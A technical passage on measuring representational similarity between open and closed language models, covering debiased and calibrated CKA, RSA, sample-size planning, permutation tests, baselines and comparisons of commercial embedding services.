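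That score is misleading, since model B gives inputs 3 and 4 the same activation and model A doesn't. Four inputs make only six pairs, and requiring each of the four rows to sum to zero leaves two free numbers in each table. Debiasing corrects the average error, but a score from a few inputs can still be far off in either direction. A debiased score can also be negative, and unrelated models often score slightly below zero.

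*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) tested both versions of CKA on data with no real match. It first compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of columns (the formula for unequal widths gives about 0.07 for 10 columns and 0.71 for 250,000), while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

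They then compared two image-recognition networks with human brain responses, using fMRI scans for 720 images and magnetic recordings for 1,854. Shuffling the brain data so that its rows no longer matched the networks' images lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for the scans and not at all for the magnetic recordings. Debiased CKA fell to zero on the shuffled data. On the unshuffled data, it was small but positive for the scans and showed no match for the magnetic recordings. It also recovered a known pattern in which early visual areas match early network layers and later areas match later layers.

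Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA gives shuffled data high scores because it responds to a general structure in brain data. A simpler explanation is that shuffling reorders the diagonal entries but leaves them positive, so they still add to the score.

A developer's Gram matrix or a table of squared distances is enough to compute debiased CKA. The score is still slightly biased because it is a ratio of estimates, but the bias shrinks as the number of inputs $n$ grows.

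### When the developer releases only some of the units

A developer might agree to release activations for 256 of a model's 4,096 columns, or a Gram matrix computed from those columns. This causes a separate bias, usually in the opposite direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low. If the open model is complete and the developer picks $Q$ units of the closed model at random, the expected score is about

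$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+(\gamma-1)/Q}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the closed model's effective dimension. With 256 units, a perfect match would score 0.92 if $\gamma$ is 50 but only 0.58 if $\gamma$ is 500. Adding inputs doesn't raise these scores. The formula assumes that the units vary by similar amounts and come from a very large population, so it overstates the drop in score when the developer releases a large share of the model's units.

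Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA stayed at zero for random matrices of any width, and concluded that the number of columns no longer affected it. Chun and colleagues argue that this holds only when the true similarity is zero, because zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. To test this on real data, they split the electrodes in one area of a monkey's visual system into two separate sets, which should have a CKA of 1. Ordinary and debiased CKA were both clearly below 1 and depended on the number of electrodes.

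Their corrected score stayed close to 1. It extends debiasing to units as well as inputs by leaving out the terms that pair a unit with itself. This requires the activations, because a Gram matrix is already summed over units. By the same logic, a developer could return two Gram matrices computed from separate random sets of units. The analyst would center both as for debiased CKA, multiply their matching entries, and use the sum of the products in place of the closed model's sum of squares.

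*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) traces the loss to the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, which are the main patterns in how the inputs differ. With few units, the strongest patterns survive fairly well, but weaker ones blend into each other and no longer match anything in the other model.

Using only a few units can change which model appears most similar. In a simulation with 200 inputs, Kang and colleagues built one model that matched a simulated brain on its three strongest patterns, and another that matched it on the next three and was more similar overall. With only 30 of the brain's units, the first model scored higher. An auditor choosing an open model as a surrogate for a closed one could make the same mistake.

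Kang and colleagues also estimate the full population's score by assuming that the eigenvalues follow a power law and working backward. In a simulation of two identical populations, about 20 units were enough to bring the estimate close to 1. The method also gave higher scores on recordings from a monkey's visual cortex, but the true similarity there is unknown, so those scores don't confirm that the method is accurate.

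The easiest solution is to ask for a Gram matrix computed from all the units. Including all of them is especially important for language models, because a small subset may miss the few units with extremely large values.

### Precision comes from inputs, not pairs

The pairs of inputs in an RSA comparison are not independent. A set of 1,024 inputs has 523,776 pairs, and one unusual sentence changes 1,023 of them. Treating the pairs as independent would give an RSA score near zero a standard error of about 0.0014, which is usually far too small. For models with some real similarity, the standard error typically falls with the square root of the number of inputs, so halving it takes four times as many sentences.

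To estimate the standard error, the analyst should resample inputs and keep all the pairs among them. The usual bootstrap draws $n$ inputs with replacement, so some appear more than once. Copies of an input have identical representations within each model, which brings back the bias that debiasing removed.

Drawing half of the inputs without replacement avoids duplicates. The analyst computes debiased CKA on many random halves, and the standard deviation of those scores approximates the standard error of the full set's score. Using fewer inputs makes the scores vary more, but overlap between the halves makes them vary less, and the two effects cancel. If 1,000 random halves of a 1,024-sentence set have a standard deviation of 0.03, a rough 95 percent interval extends 0.06 on either side of the full set's score.

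If the sentences come in groups, such as paraphrases of the same sentence, the analyst should draw whole groups rather than individual sentences. Fifty paraphrases of each of 20 sentences provide 1,000 inputs, but the precision may be closer to that of 20 inputs. The interval applies only to sentences of the same kind, so one calculated from news sentences does not give a margin of error for computer code.

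Computing the closed model's matrix from a subset of its units also adds uncertainty. Chun and colleagues show that the variance of the estimates behind CKA has one part that shrinks as the number of inputs grows and another that shrinks as the number of units grows. Resampling sentences measures only the first part.

### Choosing the number of inputs

The analyst can do most of the planning on open models before asking a developer for anything.

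1. **Run a pilot.** Put about 1,000 sentences of the intended kind through two open models and estimate each one's effective dimension. To bring the chance baseline of ordinary CKA down to 0.05, $n$ has to be about 19 times the effective dimension, which means 950 inputs for a value of 50 and 9,500 for a value of 500. Debiased CKA and RSA don't need this many, but the estimate shows how misleading an ordinary score would be.
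2. **Set the precision.** Decide how small a difference matters. An auditor choosing between two surrogates that score 0.60 and 0.65 needs a much smaller standard error than one who only wants to rule out a score near zero.
3. **Plot the score against $n$.** Draw many random subsets of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 sentences, and plot the average and spread of each measure. Ordinary CKA should fall toward debiased CKA as $n$ grows. Debiased CKA should stay roughly level while its spread narrows. If it keeps drifting, look for outliers or rare kinds of sentence that small subsets usually miss.
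4. **Split the set in half.** Compute the score separately on two halves that share no sentences, and repeat with other random splits. If several open models are candidates, check whether the same one comes first in both halves.
5. **Stop at the plateau.** Double $n$ until doubling changes the score by less than the chosen precision and the standard error is small enough. Fix this rule before looking at the closed model's scores, since stopping when the result looks good would bias it.

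The closed model may need more inputs than the open ones in the pilot, so it makes sense to request about twice as many. The analyst can then repeat steps 3 and 4 on the closed model without another run, because deleting rows and the matching columns from a Gram matrix leaves the Gram matrix for the remaining inputs. Storage limits the size of the request. At 32-bit precision, a matrix for 10,000 inputs takes 400 megabytes, and one for 40,960 takes 6.7 gigabytes.

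### Set sizes in recent studies

Most recent studies use somewhere between a few hundred and a few thousand inputs.

| Study | Inputs in one comparison | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Khosla, neighbors in one group | 50 sentences | 1,225 |
| Wu and Khosla, anchors of one class | 150 sentences | 11,175 |
| Murphy and colleagues, brain scans | 720 images | 258,840 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,024 captions | 523,776 |
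| Gröger and colleagues, images and text | 1,024 image–text pairs | 523,776 |
| Gröger and colleagues, video and text | 1,024 videos | 523,776 |
| Chun and colleagues, electrode recordings | 2,000 images | 1,999,000 |
| Schiekiera and colleagues | 5,000 nouns | 12,497,500 |

The small size of Wu and Khosla's groups, 50 inputs each, matters less because they use RSA, which small sets don't inflate, and average over 150 groups. For ordinary CKA, even 1,024 inputs can be too few. In Gröger and colleagues' comparison of images and text, the ratio of model width to number of inputs ranges from 0.19 to 8. If activations varied equally in every direction, two unrelated models of equal width would score 0.16 at the lower ratio and 0.89 at the higher one, so the same inputs would favor wide models over narrow ones.

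### When the closed model's width is unknown

Debiased CKA, RSA and neighbor overlap don't require the width. The analyst can also calculate the chance baseline of ordinary CKA without it, using the centered Gram matrices $\tilde K$. First compute each model's effective dimension in the sample:

$$\hat\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\tilde K_{ii}\right)^2}{\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}^2}$$

The average CKA over every possible reordering of one model's rows is then exactly

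$$\frac{\sqrt{\hat\gamma_A\hat\gamma_B}}{n-1}$$

For the three toy sentences, $\hat\gamma$ is 256/232, or about 1.10, in both models. Dividing by 2 gives 0.55, the average of the six scores at the start.

If the developer returns only a CKA score, the analyst should ask for the debiased version or the closed model's $\hat\gamma$. If neither is available, the analyst can still use the open model to put an upper limit on the chance baseline. A centered Gram matrix can't have an effective dimension above $n-1$, so the baseline can't exceed $\sqrt{\hat\gamma_{\text{open}}/(n-1)}$. For an open model with an effective dimension of 50, that limit is about 0.22 with 1,024 inputs and 0.07 with 10,000, whatever the closed model's width. The limit applies to the average over shuffles, so an individual shuffle can score higher.

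## Telling a real match from chance

Individual shuffles score above and below the average over all shuffles, so a match that beats the average can still be due to chance. If the average is 0.48 and two models score 0.52, the analyst needs to know how often a shuffle scores at least 0.52. Gröger and colleagues address this with permutation calibration, which works with any similarity measure.

### Permutation calibration

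1. Compute the score with the rows correctly matched. Call it $s_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's matrix and compute the score again. Do this $K$ times, with a new random order each time.
3. Choose a level $\alpha$, usually 0.05, which is the acceptable risk of mistaking unrelated models for a match. Sort the observed score and the $K$ shuffled scores together from lowest to highest. The critical value $\tau$ is the score at position $(1-\alpha)(K+1)$, rounded up.
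4. Rescale the observed score:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

5. Report the p-value next to it:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled scores at or above } s_{\text{obs}}}{K+1}$$

With 200 shuffles and $\alpha$ at 0.05, the critical value is the 191st lowest of 201 scores. If the critical value is 0.50 and the observed CKA is 0.62, the calibrated score is (0.62 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.24. If no shuffle reached 0.62, the p-value is 1/201, about 0.005, which is the lowest possible with 200 shuffles. An observed score of 0.48 would become 0 because it is below the critical value, and a perfect match would stay at 1.

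Dividing by $1-\tau$ matters because scores above chance can fall in only part of the scale. In an earlier example, two models with a true CKA of 0.25 scored 0.85 on ordinary CKA, with a chance baseline of 0.80. Subtracting the baseline leaves 0.05, and dividing that by the remaining 0.20 recovers 0.25. The critical value is usually a little above the average shuffled score, so the calibrated score is slightly lower.

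Calibration can't make up for a very small stimulus set. The three toy sentences have only six possible orders, so about one shuffle in six restores the correct one. Even their perfect CKA of 1 therefore has a p-value of about 0.17.

A developer's Gram matrix is enough for all of this, because shuffling the inputs only reorders its rows and columns in the same way. For CKA, each shuffle changes only the numerator. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles take 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card. Procrustes distance and CCA take longer because each shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition.

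In their simulations, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. But shuffling also provides a p-value and works for measures without a debiasing formula, such as neighbor overlap.

### Tests on synthetic data

Gröger and colleagues tested the method on pairs of unrelated random matrices, using 128 to 4,096 inputs, widths of 128 to 2,048, 200 shuffles and an $\alpha$ of 0.05. Calibrated scores stayed at zero whatever the ratio of width to inputs, and the rate of false matches was at most about 5 percent, the limit set by $\alpha$. The results were similar when the random numbers included more extreme values than a normal distribution produces. When the researchers added a shared signal to both matrices, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength.

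The critical values were stable after about 50 shuffles, but calibrated scores needed 100 to 200, so Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200. An analyst who tests many open models needs more shuffles. With 20 candidates, the simplest correction for multiple tests requires a p-value of 0.0025 or lower, which takes at least 399 shuffles.

### Why the best pair of layers scores too high

Analysts often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and two with 80 layers have 6,400. If the models are unrelated, every pair is another chance for an accidentally high score.

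Gröger and colleagues show that if each unrelated pair has an average score of at most $\mu$ and chance variation of size $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ pairs is at most

$$\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The last term grows slowly. It is about 12 percent larger for 6,400 pairs than for 1,024. But deeper models are usually wider too, and width raises $\mu$ for ordinary CKA.

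Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't solve the problem, because the analyst still picks the luckiest result. The remedy is to put the search inside the shuffling:

1. Draw one random order and apply it to every layer of one model.
2. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep only the maximum.
3. Repeat this $K$ times, and take the critical value and p-value from the $K$ maxima and the observed maximum.

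Neighboring layers have similar activations, so their scores rise and fall together, and 1,024 layer pairs give far fewer than 1,024 independent chances of a high score. Using the same shuffled order for all layers preserves this dependence. Shuffling each layer separately would usually make the critical value too high.

Suppose the 0.62 in the worked case was the best score from 1,024 pairs. If the critical value for the maximum is 0.55 rather than 0.50, the calibrated score falls from 0.24 to 0.16.

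Gröger and colleagues tested this on synthetic models with 2 to 128 layers and no shared signal. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers, but the calibrated maximum did not. The layers in these models were independent, so the test probably exaggerates the inflation in real models. The same procedure works for any other summary of the layer scores, including the average of each layer's best match score.

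### When the developer releases one unnamed layer

If the developer returns a Gram matrix for one layer without saying which, the analyst can compare it with every layer of the open model and calibrate the highest similarity score against the maximum expected by chance. For a 32-layer open model, that means 32 comparisons. A significant result supports the claim that this layer of the closed model resembles some layer of the open one, but not that the two models' representations change similarly from layer to layer.

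The best-matching layer shows only roughly where the unnamed layer is. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports that texts have similar nearest neighbors in corresponding layers of different open models. In one example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B matched layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and layer 30 matched layer 40. The Llama model has 32 layers and the Gemma model has 42, so the first match pairs a layer 31 percent of the way through one model with a layer 48 percent of the way through the other.

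The developer may also have tried many layers and released the one with the highest score. The analyst's shuffles don't repeat that search, so they can't account for it. Ideally, the two agree on the layer before anyone computes a score. Otherwise, the analyst can assume the developer tried every layer and divide $\alpha$ by an upper limit on the number of layers. For 200 layers, the p-value then has to be 0.00025 or less, which takes at least 3,999 shuffles. This protects against a false match but doesn't correct the size of the calibrated score.

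### What to compare the score with

Two models can easily score above chance. In Gröger and colleagues' comparison of images and captions, all 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model did. Two language models given the same English sentences should nearly always score above chance as well, so the analyst needs other scores for comparison, computed with the same sentences, layers and measure.

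Two runs of the closed model on the same sentences should score almost exactly 1. If they score 0.97, the missing 0.03 comes from the procedure, and a slightly lower score between the closed model and another model is weak evidence that the two models differ. Comparing the closed model's bare-text matrix with the matrix from the chat run in the earlier specification also shows how much context alone changes its geometry.

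**Sibling checkpoints** are models that share a parent, such as a base model and its chat version. *REEF* (2024) uses CKA to detect whether one model was derived from another. Llama-2-7B and models derived from it had an average CKA of 0.993 at corresponding layers, while unrelated models scored low. But *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which repeats the method on 34 models with 200 queries, reports a CKA of only 0.816 between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version at one layer. Ranking candidate parents by CKA put the right one first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21. These are ordinary CKA scores from few inputs, so chance may account for part of them. The analyst should measure a pair of open siblings rather than rely on a published figure.

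An untrained network, with random weights, shows how much similarity comes from the inputs and the architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 open models on 800 reasoning problems. Untrained pairs had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained pairs. Chance may have inflated the CKA for untrained pairs, but it can't explain their neighbor overlap, which was 0.592, compared with 0.435 for trained pairs. With five neighbors and 800 problems, unrelated models would have an overlap of about 0.006.

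Cárdenas Piepereit found the opposite for neighbor overlap, which was three to six times higher after training. The inputs may explain the difference, because he chose pairs of related concepts whose names look different, while Usama and Chang took problems from four benchmarks, each with its own format. An untrained network can group problems by format or shared words without representing their meaning. The choice of layers also matters, since Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models.

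An outsider can compare the closed model with an untrained copy of the open one, even though they can't randomize the closed model's weights. If the trained open model scores no higher than its untrained copy, the score isn't evidence that training made the open model more like the closed one.

A **text-overlap baseline** treats word counts as if they were a model's representations. Each sentence is a row, each word in the vocabulary is a column, and rare words get more weight, a scheme called TF-IDF. The Gram matrix computed from these rows can go into CKA or RSA like any other. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which two texts count as similar if they share vocabulary with the same training documents.

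Simple baselines can perform well. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that classifiers using only TF-IDF scored 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and jailbreak attempts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For sentiment, which depends on how words combine, TF-IDF scored 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a classifier transferred between models' activations. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025), older methods that give each word one fixed vector matched human similarity judgements better (RSA above 0.5) than BERT (0.24 to 0.37) or GPT-2 (0.14). An auditor who finds that two models arrange harmful and harmless requests alike should therefore check whether word counts produce the same arrangement.

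Murphy and Brostow (2026) show in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* how much such comparisons can change the interpretation of a score. For each of 1,456 words, they computed the direction in a layer's activation space that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then used debiased CKA to compare how 23 open language models arrange these directions, pairing only models from different families.

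| Comparison | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|
| Word labels shuffled | 0.002 |
| Layers randomized, trained output vectors kept | 0.57 |
| Output vectors alone | 0.64 |
| Word directions in late layers | 0.78 |

Ten of the models still score 0.57 with their layers randomized, because the residual stream carries information from the trained output vectors back through those layers. The trained layers add about 0.21 to reach the full score of 0.78, much less than a comparison with 0.002 suggests. Murphy and Brostow also removed what they could predict from how often words occur together and from a standard set of word vectors. The score was still 0.72, so those word statistics explain little of the match.

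### Reporting a score for an open and a closed model

The table below shows the worked case with its reference points. All the numbers are invented, and each row has a critical value computed from its own shuffles.

| Comparison | CKA | Critical value | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, two runs | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Open model and its chat-tuned sibling | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| **Closed model and open model** | **0.62** | **0.50** | **0.24** |
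| Closed model and word counts | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Closed model and untrained open model | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Before calibration, the untrained model seems to resemble the closed model more than the trained model does. Calibration reverses this order because the comparison with the untrained model has a higher critical value.

A fair summary is that, on these 1,000 news sentences and at the layers tested, the two models are more alike than chance explains (calibrated CKA 0.24, p = 0.005) but much less alike than two sibling models. The closed model is almost as similar to simple word counts (0.16) as it is to the open model. The analyst should add standard errors computed from random halves of the sentences, since the gap between 0.24 and 0.16 may not be reliable.

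The difference between 0.24 and 0.16 doesn't measure shared meaning, because the two scores can reflect overlapping patterns. A better check is to remove the word-count table from both Gram matrices, using Cui and colleagues' correction, and calibrate the new score. If the calibrated score drops to zero, shared words may explain the whole match.

### Grouped inputs and the missing scale

The p-value is valid only if the rows are exchangeable, meaning that every order would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. Grouped inputs break this assumption. In the earlier example of cooking and finance sentences, two models that shared only the split between topics had a CKA above 0.99. Shuffling all the sentences mixes the topics, so the real order gives a much higher CKA than the shuffled ones.

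Gröger and colleagues recommend restricting the shuffles to match the grouping. If the analyst shuffles sentences only within each topic, every shuffle preserves the split between topics, so the critical value is also above 0.99 and the calibrated score should be about zero. To test whether two models agree on how groups relate, the analyst can instead shuffle whole groups of equal size. This test needs more than a few groups, because three groups can be ordered in only six ways.

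Calibration fixes only the two ends of the scale. A calibrated CKA of 0.24 doesn't mean that the models share 24 percent of their features, and a neighbor overlap of 0.24 may indicate a different amount of agreement. A stricter significance level $\alpha$ also lowers the score by raising the critical value. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that representational similarity has no ground-truth scale, so no calibrated score can serve by itself as the threshold for calling an open model a good surrogate.

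## Comparing the vectors that embedding services return

Embedding services are the only services that give any customer vectors from a closed model. The analyst can choose the inputs, add more when a score is imprecise, and run every shuffle and baseline without asking anyone.

This comparison is also cheap. OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* lists the price of its larger model as about one dollar for 9,615 pages of 800 tokens, so 10,000 sentences of 20 tokens each cost less than three cents. OpenAI also lets customers share the vectors, so other researchers can check the result.

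### What the vectors are

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small returns vectors with 1,536 entries, and text-embedding-3-large returns vectors with 3,072. In a search, a program retrieves the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector.

An embedding model is typically a transformer that pools its final activations into a single vector, either by averaging them or by taking one token's activation. Training moves the vectors of matching texts, such as a question and its answer, closer together and those of other texts farther apart. Providers don't have to disclose how they pool the activations or train the model.

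OpenAI also scales every vector to length 1. The inner product of two vectors is then the cosine of the angle between them, and their squared distance is 2 minus twice that cosine. Scaling discards the original lengths, but it also keeps any two vectors at most 2 apart. A single text's vector therefore can't dominate CKA as easily as an activation with a huge length can.

Embedding vectors are a poor substitute for the activations of the same company's chat model, because training for search has changed how the embedding model represents text, and the two models may not share any weights. OpenAI's guide gives September 2021 as the knowledge cutoff for the text-embedding-3 models, which suggests that they aren't derived from the company's current chat models.

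An analyst can estimate how much training for search changes the geometry by comparing an open chat model with an embedding model built on it, such as Qwen3 and Qwen3-Embedding. If the two have a low calibrated CKA on the chosen sentences, the vectors from a closed service probably reveal little about the provider's chat model, even if the provider built its embedding model from it.

### An early comparison with open models

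Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, compared 19 embedding models, partly to find open substitutes for closed ones. The closed models were the two OpenAI models and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. The texts came from five public search collections, ranging in size from NFCorpus (3,600 documents) to TREC-COVID (171,000). They cut the documents into passages of 256 tokens, computed linear CKA over the passages in each collection, and averaged the results.

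They also compared the ten passages that each model retrieved for a query, averaging over 25 queries per collection. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of passages in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of ten that share $s$ passages have a Jaccard similarity of $s/(20-s)$ but a nearest-neighbor overlap of $s/10$, so the two measures are on different scales.

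| Closed model | Closest open model by CKA | Agreement on the top ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | SFR-Embedding-Mistral | Usually highest with the same model; about 0.6 at best on smaller collections, 0.18 on TREC-COVID |
| text-embedding-3-small | SFR-Embedding-Mistral | Similar scores for several open models |
| embed-english-v3.0 | e5-large-v2 | A different open model in each collection; 0.51 at best |

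A Jaccard similarity of 0.6 means the lists share seven or eight passages out of ten, while 0.18 means about three. Even three is far above chance, since in a collection of 171,000 passages, lists from two unrelated models would share less than one passage per thousand queries.

Width may have helped SFR-Embedding-Mistral, because ordinary CKA favors wide models when there are few inputs. It was the widest model in the study, with 4,096 entries per vector, followed by text-embedding-3-large. But agreement on the top ten doesn't depend on width, and it usually identified the same model, so width probably isn't the whole explanation.

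### How similar models can retrieve different passages

CKA draws on every pair of passages, and the two passages in most pairs have little to do with each other. CKA rises when two models both place passages about vaccines far from passages about hospital budgets. A search depends on much smaller differences, such as which of 50 passages about the same vaccine is slightly closer to the question.

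Suppose two models' similarity scores for a query follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9 across all passages. With 1,000 passages, the models' top-ten lists share between five and six passages on average. With 100,000 passages and the same correlation, they share between three and four. The larger collection has more passages with scores close to the top ten, so small disagreements between the models change more of the list.

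Another reason is that Caspari and colleagues computed CKA on the passages alone, but a search also depends on where each model places the query. Two models could arrange the passages identically and still retrieve different ones if they placed the query differently.

This fits the drop on larger collections, but the collections also differ in subject, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of size. Searching random subsets of TREC-COVID would test that effect directly. Whatever the cause of the drop, a company that replaces a closed embedding model with the open model closest to it by CKA will probably get different search results.

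### Comparisons that include current services

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compared text-embedding-3-small, Cohere's service and Google's gemini-embedding-001 with two open models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and e5-mistral-7b-instruct. Linear CKA between pairs of models ranged from 0.595 to 0.881.

Gorbett and Jana used samples of 2,000 and 5,000 texts. If the vectors varied equally in every direction, the chance baseline for CKA between the OpenAI and Google models would be 0.51 with 2,000 texts and 0.30 with 5,000. Real embeddings vary much less evenly, so the baseline is probably far lower, but Gorbett and Jana describe a shuffled control only for SVCCA, not for CKA. Their texts also came from several datasets, and clusters of similar texts can raise CKA by themselves.

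They then tested whether one model's vectors could replace another's. They trained a classifier on the target model's vectors, fitted a linear map from the source model's vectors to the target's, and ran the classifier on the mapped vectors. A classifier trained on Gemini vectors sorted news stories into four topics with 92.6 percent accuracy on Gemini vectors and 91.6 percent on mapped OpenAI vectors. The largest drop was from 97.0 to 91.2 percent, when a question-type classifier trained on Cohere vectors received mapped Gemini vectors.

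This is weaker evidence of shared geometry than it may seem. A linear classifier with four classes uses at most three independent directions, so a map can preserve the classifier's accuracy while distorting all the other directions. The researchers also fitted the map on texts from the same task.

When Gorbett and Jana fitted the mapping on unrelated text from Wikipedia and film reviews, accuracy with mapped OpenAI vectors was 85.9 percent on the news topics but only 53.5 percent on the 14 categories of DBpedia, an encyclopedia dataset. Classifiers trained on Gemini's own vectors reached 92.1 and 99.1 percent, respectively. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relationship between two models' outputs is largely independent of the task, but the DBpedia result fits that conclusion poorly.

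Another experiment, by Gorbett and Jana, bears on how much can be inferred about the rest of a network from its final outputs. They mapped activations between two open chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and used the receiving model's output layer to answer 100 multiple-choice questions. Mapping last-layer activations gave 70 percent accuracy in one direction and 58 percent in the other, but mapping activations from a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the network gave zero.

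They infer that the models are linearly compatible only in their last one or two layers. However, an output layer is trained on final activations, so middle layers could score zero even if they match well. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the middle layers match, and outsiders can't find out through an embedding service.

### Translating between spaces without paired texts

An analyst who can query a service can embed the same texts with a closed and an open model and fit a map between the two sets of vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attempted a harder case, in which an attacker has stolen a database of vectors but has neither the texts nor access to the model that embedded them. The attacker can only embed other texts with a different model.

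Their method, vec2vec, trains a network to translate vectors from each model's space to the other's through a shared space. Training combines four requirements:

1. Translated vectors should be hard to distinguish from genuine ones, both in the shared space and in the target space. Separate networks learn to tell them apart, and the translator learns to defeat those networks.
2. A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own space should return almost unchanged.
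3. So should a vector that goes to the other model's space and back.
4. The inner products between vectors should stay the same after translation.

The fourth requirement makes second-order comparison a training goal. In one test pair, dropping this requirement reduced the share of correct matches from 91 percent to zero.

For each pair of models, Jha and colleagues trained on two non-overlapping sets of a million short passages. They then translated new vectors and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates in the target space was the vector for the same text. Across the 20 directions between five text models, the nearest candidate was correct 82 to 100 percent of the time. The average cosine between the translated and true vectors was at most 0.92 in the results table, although the introduction gives 0.96.

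Six of the 20 directions are between models built on BERT, an older open text encoder. In these six, the vectors found the right match at least 99 percent of the time even without translation. The other 14 are better evidence, because there the untranslated vectors did no better than guessing.

The method is also fragile. Only 3 of 15 training runs for one pair of unrelated models reached 80 percent accuracy within the allotted time. The main results use the best of several runs. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training text, accuracy between models with different foundations fell to between 1 and 60 percent.

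All seven models in the study are open, including CLIP, which handles images as well as text, and a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. The results therefore don't show that anyone can translate vectors from a closed service without paired texts.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) reached similar accuracy with a simpler method. It groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters and matches the clusters by comparing their tables of similarities. It repeats this 30 times, then uses each text's similarities to the matched clusters to find approximate counterparts in the other space. Finally, it fits and refines a rotation. With 60,000 texts, the method found the right match 96 to 100 percent of the time and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics card for vec2vec.

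The map is linear and close to a rotation, so it can't do this by bending one space to fit the other. That makes Dar's result more direct evidence of shared geometry than vec2vec's. But the average cosine between a mapped vector and its true counterpart was only 0.49 to 0.71, after subtracting each model's average vector. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. In a space with 768 dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so a text can be matched correctly among thousands even when the two models place it quite differently. Dar tested five of the same open models and no closed service.

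### Settings that can spoil a comparison

Some services embed a search query differently from a document. Google's *Embeddings* lists eight task types for gemini-embedding-001, including separate ones for queries and documents. The newer gemini-embedding-2 doesn't support the task type setting, so the customer has to write the task into the text. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Embedding 2 Preview appears to ignore task_type*, reports that the preview version accepted the setting but returned identical vectors for every task.

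An analyst should use the same mode for every text, preferably one meant for judging similarity, and should report any words added to the input. Embedding a few texts in two modes shows whether the setting has any effect.

Sending texts in batches can also cause errors. If several strings are passed directly to gemini-embedding-2, it combines them into one vector, whereas gemini-embedding-001 returns one for each. The analyst should check that the number of vectors equals the number of texts.

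OpenAI and Google both let customers shorten vectors by dropping entries from the end. According to OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ*, vectors shortened through the service's setting still have length 1, but customers who shorten them afterwards have to rescale them. Google rescales shortened vectors from gemini-embedding-2 but not from gemini-embedding-001. For example, the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) has length 1, but dropping its last entry reduces its length to 0.6. Another text's vector might lose almost none of its length, so the two texts would have unequal weight in CKA.

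Shortened vectors are also not a random sample of the full ones, because both companies train their models to make the early entries useful by themselves. Chun and colleagues' correction for missing units therefore doesn't apply. Google reports almost the same benchmark score for gemini-embedding-001 at 768 entries (67.99) as at 2,048 (68.16), but vectors with similar scores can still differ in geometry, so it is safer to request full-length ones.

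Length limits differ as well. OpenAI's *Create embeddings* and Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* both give a maximum of 8,192 tokens per text. Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 and most of the open models that Caspari and colleagues tested accept only 512. Passages of about 256 tokens fit within both limits and leave enough room for differences between tokenizers.

A result applies only to the version tested. OpenAI still offers the models that Caspari and colleagues used in 2024, but Gorbett and Jana's figures for Google don't cover gemini-embedding-2. That model and the Google model they tested both return 3,072 entries by default, so a script that switched from one to the other partway through a stimulus set would run without an error. This is another reason to resend the first few texts at the end.

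## Comparing when only probabilities or text are available

Chat services don't return vectors, so outsiders comparing the chat model itself must work from a few log-probabilities or from text. Researchers have used open models to test how much they can infer about the activations from either.

### One direction of the last layer

Log-odds are a projection of the final activation onto $v$, the difference between two token vectors, so changes to the activation at right angles to $v$ don't affect them. In toy model A, where $v$ = (1, −1), moving the cat sentence from (2, 1) to (6, 5) leaves its log-odds at 1.

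A second pair of tokens at the same position adds another direction. Suppose its difference vector is (1, 1):

| Sentence | Activation | Log-odds along (1, −1) | Log-odds along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat slept. | (2, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| The dog slept. | (1, 2) | −1 | 3 |
| Interest rates rose. | (−3, 0) | −3 | −3 |

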